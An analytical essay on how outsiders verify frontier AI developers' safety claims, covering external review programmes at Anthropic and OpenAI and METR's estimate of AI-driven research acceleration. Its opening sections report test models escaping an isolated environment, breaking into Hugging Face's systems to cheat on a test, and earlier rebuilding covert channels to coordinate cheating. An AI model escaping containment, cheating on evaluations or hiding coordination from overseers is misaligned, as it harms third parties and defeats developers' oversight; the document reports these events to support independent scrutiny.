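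An incident can test a developer's claims under conditions the developer did not choose. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test.

The break-in directly disproved the assumption that OpenAI's test environment could contain the models inside it. It also showed that OpenAI had underestimated the model. OpenAI had identified escape as a danger in its framework but had not protected itself against it.

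The incident is weaker evidence against OpenAI's published classifications. OpenAI had written that two GPT-5.6 models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. To refute that, a critic would have to show that one of those two models could also have broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that those systems counted as hardened, but accounts of the break-in describe an unreleased model. The incident did give readers good reason to expect that the GPT-5.6 classification would not apply to OpenAI's best models for long, and within three weeks OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

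Events before the break-in reveal more about OpenAI's practices. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had received unintentionally impossible tasks weeks earlier and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their means of communication, and they later used it during the break-in. A company can classify its models carefully and still respond badly to a warning like this, which the test scores in a system card would not show.

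Outsiders learned about the warning signs only because the later harm reached another company. Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion and used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events. When a model misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems, nobody else has such records. The developer may miss an incident or keep it private, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that its models are safe.

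OpenAI later said that its production safeguards, the protections on the products it sells, would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, because hacking tests often run without those protections. Outsiders can check whether the released product refuses to help with an attack, but they can't find out whether the same protections would have stopped a group of agents that was pursuing a test score inside OpenAI, with no user making a harmful request.

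OpenAI could support the claim by running records of the agents' activity through its production monitors and publishing how early the monitors would have raised an alarm. Preferably, an outside body would choose the records. Even a good result would apply only to the public products, whereas this attack began inside the company.

### Proving which model a tester used

Outside tests would be more convincing if testers could prove that they had used the model that the developer sells. The simplest proposal is for developers to publish a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. On the day of the test, the developer would compute the hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector could later compute the hash of the released weights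 and compare the two.

The public can't compute the second hash without the weights, so publishing the first mainly makes it riskier for the developer to lie to a future inspector. A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer's servers use that file, and it doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model unless the developer hashes those as well. If the developer trained the model further to make the rarely refusing version used in dangerous-capability tests, that version's hash will legitimately differ from the released model's. The developer would have to document how it produced one from the other.

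A second proposal is the replayable test, in which the developer publishes the questions, settings and answers so that anyone can run the test again on the released model. The answers will rarely match word for word, because models usually generate text partly at random and small differences in computing hardware can change the result. The person repeating the test has to compare scores instead of exact wording.

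Replaying a short test is a poor way to tell whether a model has changed. Suppose a model scored 60% on 50 questions and an outsider replays the test. If chance affects the two runs independently, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 10 percentage points. The score might have to change by as much as 20 points before a reader could confidently say that the model was different. With 1,000 questions, a change of about 4 points would be enough. Replaying also works badly for dangerous questions, since developers won't publish them and the released model should refuse to answer.

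Private queries would let an evaluator test a model without getting the weights, which the developer won't hand over, or revealing the test questions, which the developer could train on. In principle, the two could put the weights and questions into protected hardware that runs the test, releases only the score, and issues a signed record of which model it loaded. Cryptographic methods could provide a similar guarantee with less trust in the hardware, but they require far more computing, which is a serious obstacle for very large models.

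For closed frontier models, these methods are still closer to proposals than to normal practice. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. An API doesn't prove which weights produced its answers, so a tester using one has to trust the company about which version it tested. Replay is more developed for the analysis of results, where METR's public code and data made ErnestScribbler's check possible.

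Outsiders can check a developer's claims much more thoroughly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, than for closed ones. They can hash the exact file, test it repeatedly and train away its refusals to see what it can do, although an attacker can remove the same safeguards.

### Which claims a reader can check

The ratings below assume a closed model that the public can use. "Partly" means that outsiders can test some of the claim or could disprove it, but can't confirm all of it.

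| Typical claim in a system card | Rating | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| "We applied this threshold" | Checkable by anyone | Compare the wording with the framework in force that day |
| "The model scores 80% on this public benchmark" | Checkable by anyone, if the developer gives the full set-up | Run the benchmark on the released model |
| "The model rarely cheats or follows hidden instructions" | Partly checkable | Run public tests, though the model may behave differently when it recognises one |
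| "The model refuses 95% of harmful requests" | Partly checkable | Try other requests, since the developer's own set is usually private |
| "The model improves on its predecessor" | Partly checkable | Compare the two cards and look for changes in the test conditions |
| "An outside body tested the model" | Partly checkable | Look for that body's own report and any limits on what it could publish |
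| "The model found unknown flaws in real software" | Partly checkable, once the developer names the software | Confirm that the flaws existed, but not that the model found them unaided |
| "The model has not crossed the threshold" | Mostly taken on trust | Disprove it by demonstrating the ability; a failed attempt settles little |
| "The version we tested matches the released one" | Taken on trust | Look for large differences in public scores |
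| "Our staff work twice as fast with the model" | Taken on trust | Compare the figure with later reports |
| "We monitor the model when our staff use it" | Taken on trust | Wait for an incident or an outside review to contradict it |

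## What outside reviewers can check when a developer lets them in

Outside reviewers with access to a developer can check many of the claims that the public has to take on trust, such as which version of a model staff tested or whether anyone monitors its use. The developer decides what to show reviewers and what they can publish, which limits how much they can confirm and how much the public learns.

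### Five forms of access

In the simplest form of access, the developer lets an outside body run its own tests on a model before release, while there is still time to fix what it finds. The tester can keep its questions private, so a good result can't come from training on them. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

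Government testers also measure dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop the public from using such abilities, but tests of what a model can do don't measure those safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* expressed doubt that outsiders knew enough about the safeguards.

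A system card may also name an outside tester that reached no finding. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, says on its *Scheming research* page that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

A version with its safeguards off is more useful for checking a claim that a model is below a capability threshold, because refusals no longer hide what the model can do. METR had access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. OpenAI could therefore have blocked an unwelcome result. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its post.

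This kind of access can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted outside intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners, and noted that some cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards. Before handing over a model, a developer has good reason to ask whether the tester can contain it.

With reasoning traces and internal data, reviewers can investigate why a model behaved as it did. They can also examine events that no test reproduces, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate the break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly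 worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

Reviewers can also ask for written answers. METR used a questionnaire for its pilot Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies, and OpenAI updated its answers about the key claims for the GPT-5.6 Sol test. Such answers are only the developer's word, but a specific written claim is easier to disprove later than a general assurance.

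In the fourth form of access, a reviewer reads the developer's unredacted argument. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. A reviewer who has seen both versions can judge whether the redacted text would change a reader's mind.

METR read the private version of a section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. This version included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. By October, METR had come to believe that two routes to sabotage of safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public text suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes the review.

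METR still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also made a serious criticism of Anthropic's argument, doubting that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk if there had been one.

SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material for its pilot review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Reviewers can also get a report's text changed. After reviewing the February section on automated research, METR (2026) issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. But reviewers start from the developer's own argument, so they can easily miss problems that the developer didn't notice.

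Reviewers working inside the company can follow up leads they could not have known to ask about in advance. They can look for incidents that no report mentions and check whether staff follow the safety framework. Before autumn 2026, such visits were short. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The reviewers found new weaknesses at both companies.

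### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its policy did not yet require outside review of its risk reports, but it has sought reviews, including ones by METR and SecureBio.

Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice and has been able to request a review. Without the Trust, the company would decide both whether anyone checked its optional reports and who did it. The Trust can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but its power of approval doesn't let it appoint its own candidate. Anthropic writes that the Trust may "request" a review, which is weaker than being able to order one.

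Reviews of risk reports also arrive late. Anthropic's August report assessed its models' risk as of July 15, and METR published its two reviews on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. A review on this schedule can improve the next report but can't influence the release of the models it covers. METR did evaluate Opus 5.5 before its September release, but evaluating one model is narrower than reviewing the company's whole argument about risk.

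### The two embedded programmes of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both programmes are voluntary.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has company hardware and office space. Anthropic compares its members to the examiners that banking regulators station inside the largest banks.

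Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review.

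OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations with narrower assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

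| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, from October | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Systems open to them | Roughly those open to Anthropic's own risk team, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records, tests and documents, depending on the assignment |
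| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to speak to the team as they would to a colleague | Apollo can speak to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Internal messages | Unconfirmed | No access to the internal Slack, according to a critic |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, after redaction, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
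| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in defined categories; METR can dispute this publicly | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |

OpenAI's terms of access differ between outside organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model, raw reasoning, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will then be able to tell whether a gap in the assessment was Transluce's choice or OpenAI's.

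The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of Transluce's terms. The public knows least about these models, and outsiders have no other way to check OpenAI's claims about them. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings and can act on them, but readers of the public report won't know whether any action was needed.

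Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture is easier to defend. The company argues that evaluators also work with its competitors, that a leak would be damaging, and that architecture seldom matters for judging risk. It says it can share architectural details when they are highly relevant, with explicit internal approval. It also keeps the METR team separate from the rest of METR's staff. OpenAI may be more open on this point. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI lists source code among the resources assessors can receive. But OpenAI offers only "some of" what its own researchers use, and adjusts that to each assignment.

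### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics argue that OpenAI's programme falls well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell reviewers what they have missed. Reviewers are less likely to learn this if they can only talk to approved contacts, since the people with the most awkward information may not be on the list.

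In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that none of the assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For classifications, this is the most important omission, because an assessor could complete any of the four assignments without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the right evidence before it recommended a classification.

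Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, and worries that the dismissals will discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. The researchers may well resent the company, but readers can check their main point against the published terms.

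OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describes the access as deep and says it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

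This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Anthropic offered broader access a month earlier despite the lack of standards. But it has so far given that access to only one organisation, and OpenAI has agreed with Transluce that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027. That assessment will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than the pilot, although OpenAI and Transluce have not settled its details.

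### What a reviewer may say about redactions

On October 14, 2026, METR proposed terms for its work with developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how the redaction terms work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

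These disclosures show readers how far they can check METR's reasoning. Readers can judge a finding from the published evidence unless it depends on the missing text, in which case they have to trust METR. Without the disclosures, published evidence too weak to support such a finding would look like a flaw in METR's reasoning. Readers need this information for METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speedup, for example, because it is heavily redacted.

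METR's rights under the embedded programme are stronger. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as sensitive intellectual property. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. But according to 春夏冬, Anthropic has the final say on whether something belongs in a category. If METR publicly objects to a redaction, readers won't be able to tell who is right.

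The older terms were much weaker. For the October review of the section on misalignment, Anthropic could block publication or remove any part of the text. METR reported that the company removed nothing and that their exchanges before publication led only to small changes in wording and better methods in an experiment. A developer with a veto may therefore behave well. But if Anthropic had misused its veto, METR would have had no way to publish the review, and the public would probably never have found out.

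Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of an employee's account that nobody can document. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of the agreement.

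OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that attackers could use. It makes less sense when assessors find that the company misjudged a threshold, because attackers gain little from knowing that and customers may need to know it quickly.

### How independent the reviewers are

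Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Few current arrangements are completely free of such ties.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can probably withstand losing any one company's goodwill. Anthropic is discussing trials of embedded evaluation that METR and other nonprofits would fund.

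Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic argues that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Until one does, readers have more reason to ask for Accenture's evidence than for METR's, because a business partner has more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

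Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims unless Goodfire publishes findings that others can assess.

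Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. An organisation that specialises in testing frontier models has little work if developers stop inviting it, and one that hopes for a longer second visit, as Transluce does for 2027, has a reason to be tactful after the first. The record so far is mildly reassuring. METR reported weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and still received broad access to the company that autumn, and Apollo was willing to withhold an assessment of Opus 4.6.

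Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was at Apollo when he co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how companies govern their internal use of AI. He later worked at OpenAI, and after leaving he became one of the critics of its embedded programme, in which Apollo takes part. His case shows how small the field is, but it's hardly evidence that people who change sides go easy on their former employers. The greater danger is that evaluators may go easy on a company they hope will hire them. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods before people change roles.

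The developers' choice of reviewers is probably a bigger problem than any of these ties. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whom to invite, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since a careless visitor could leak valuable secrets. METR itself reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a company that can choose its assessor can also avoid the one most likely to find fault. The only current arrangement that puts part of this choice outside management is at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers of risk reports. OpenAI has announced no equivalent.

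### How much assurance the programmes provide

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

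The researchers described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and take a broader view of its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

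The scale is older than both current programmes, and nobody has officially placed them on it. The researchers include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so those organisations can't judge neutrally where their own work belongs. The following placements are therefore estimates based on the published terms.

| Arrangement | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | AAL-1 at most | Covers one model, in conditions the developer largely controls |
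| Review of an unredacted risk report | About AAL-1 | Covers more of the company's reasoning, but relies on evidence the company selected |
| The four assignments at OpenAI | AAL-1, with some of the access expected at AAL-2 | Assessors see internal records, but only within narrow topics |
| METR at Anthropic | Approaching AAL-2 for misalignment | Broad access and the right to report on company practices, but not a full audit |

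METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, but Anthropic as a whole has arguably not reached it. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. SecureBio is examining part of the deliberate misuse category, with much less access than METR has. No arrangement comes near AAL-4, and a developer determined to hide something from its assessors might still succeed. However, if six assessors are free to ask questions around the office, the developer would have to deceive them repeatedly.

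The researchers also recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Few findings in this field last long. For example, METR's second autumn review concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published the review.

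## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026, checked from outside

In 2026, Anthropic decided several times whether its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders could test these decisions unusually well because METR reviewed the relevant section of both risk reports, the second time as part of an 11-week study of the company's internal data. The threshold concerns a feedback loop in which a model speeds up AI research, so its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the work further. Rodriguez points out that each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe.

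### The wording of the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to automated research. METR later found that Claude mostly helped human researchers and seldom worked alone, so the dispute was about acceleration.

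For acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the usual rate. It compares the current rate with the one it would expect, and also with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

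Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two ordinary years of progress in one. In its example, a company in an ordinary year triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling its researchers' productivity. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

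The policy does not specify how to measure overall capabilities, so Anthropic can choose the measure when it makes the decision.

METR's review of the August decision refers to an "early warning threshold". Version 3.4 lists no threshold by that name, and Anthropic writes only that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. METR most likely means the acceleration test, because a company could meet it well before its models replaced the research staff.

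Anthropic revised its policy four times between the February and August risk reports. The changes it listed in August included an updated threshold for automated AI research, so the two reports didn't apply exactly the same test. The August report assessed the company's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 of the policy took effect, so that version is the right text for checking the decision.

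If Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the threshold, it plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work and to start ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. It would also have to get a full outside review of any risk report that covered such a model and withheld information readers needed to assess the conclusions. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would delay development and release as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

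### February's finding and METR's objections

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was "far from" able to fully automate research in important fields. The risk report had five pages on automated research and 45 on sabotage.

METR's review in May found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was so small that even if Anthropic had chosen it at random and all 16 had said no, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed. METR also criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. In earlier research, METR had found it difficult to get answers to such surveys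 that were right about as often as people's confidence implied.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a survey with 16 answers than in one with a thousand.

METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on whether its model could fully automate research. AI could speed up research substantially long before then, and that could be dangerous too. Improving the survey would not have fixed this if the questions were only about full automation.

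Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. But METR had since tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. METR's tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

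METR recommends the original version of this review, which covers the report as METR first received it, over the updated version, which accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Each version has an appendix that explains the differences. In the updated review, METR notes that the report still depends substantially on evidence the public can't see, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

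Keeping both versions public was good practice. If METR had published only the updated review, readers could not have seen how weak the original argument was, on which Anthropic had based its decision.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, raised the rating for automated research from February's "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mistakenly says the rating stayed at "low". It also says the rating was held with less conviction because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

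Because those tests were saturated, Anthropic needed other evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled its pace.

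Outsiders could check very little of this. The amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of research progress, because a company can produce far more code without making better models. The claim about the factor of two depended on Anthropic's private estimates.

METR could read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was much less certain than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

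METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I agree, because nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

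No one could have discovered any of this from the public report alone. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not. METR saw the private text because Anthropic had invited it to study research acceleration.

Anthropic's next figure, in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, was a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The true speedup could have been below or above two times, so the figure could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

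### METR's 11 weeks with the internal data

On November 5, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR began this work before the embedded programme that Anthropic announced in October, and the two were separate.

Four METR researchers worked on the assessment, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined time between August 12 and October 29 equalled that of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

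METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. They also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic refused to share relevant information in only a few cases. METR considered the two employees who worked most closely with it to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. Their help made the work much easier, but it also meant that METR relied on the people whose estimates it was checking.

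METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR's researchers thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

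The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates how much the result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is probably an artefact.

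Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and answers. Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI handles real research applies here too, but he uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI. His argument gives reason to doubt how much the benchmark gains matter for research, but it can't show that Anthropic's research hasn't accelerated.

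Staff reports were consistent with the benchmarks but are harder to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them on average about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls, so they have some of the weaknesses that METR criticised in May. They also illustrate why Anthropic separates productivity from progress, since models were improving only about twice as fast even if staff really were 12 times as productive.

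METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October, and called that figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI's share had grown since then.

One reason to take the findings seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He writes that Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points, but METR still concluded that the rate of improvement had doubled.

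In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, and a company's research can speed up a great deal before any of its models can cause a catastrophe.

### Whether 1.9 counts as double

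METR estimates that all causes together raised the pace to 1.9 times its old level. AI accounts for about 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which is less than double. But the interval for the total runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes two.

The threshold could count at least three things, and whether the lower figure matters depends on which it counts. The table assumes that AI's share is exactly 80%.

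| What the threshold might compare | Best estimate | Range, using METR's interval | Total speedup needed to reach two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace with the old pace | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2.0 |
| The old pace plus AI's contribution with the old pace | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 2.25 |
| Today's pace with what it would be today without AI | 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 2.7 |

The last row has the lowest figure because Anthropic would probably have sped up somewhat even without AI. If other causes account for 20% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.18, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

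Comparing today's pace with the old pace fits the policy best. The policy has a separate condition about the cause of the doubling, which would have little purpose if Anthropic had already excluded every other cause from the calculation. That condition requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial.

But the wording can also be read another way. Anthropic also compares the current rate with "the rate we'd expect", which could mean the rate it would expect today without significant help from AI. In August it publicly compared its research with the same work done without AI. Since the policy requires a doubling by both comparisons, a company that read it this way could accept all of METR's numbers and still say its best estimate was about 1.6.

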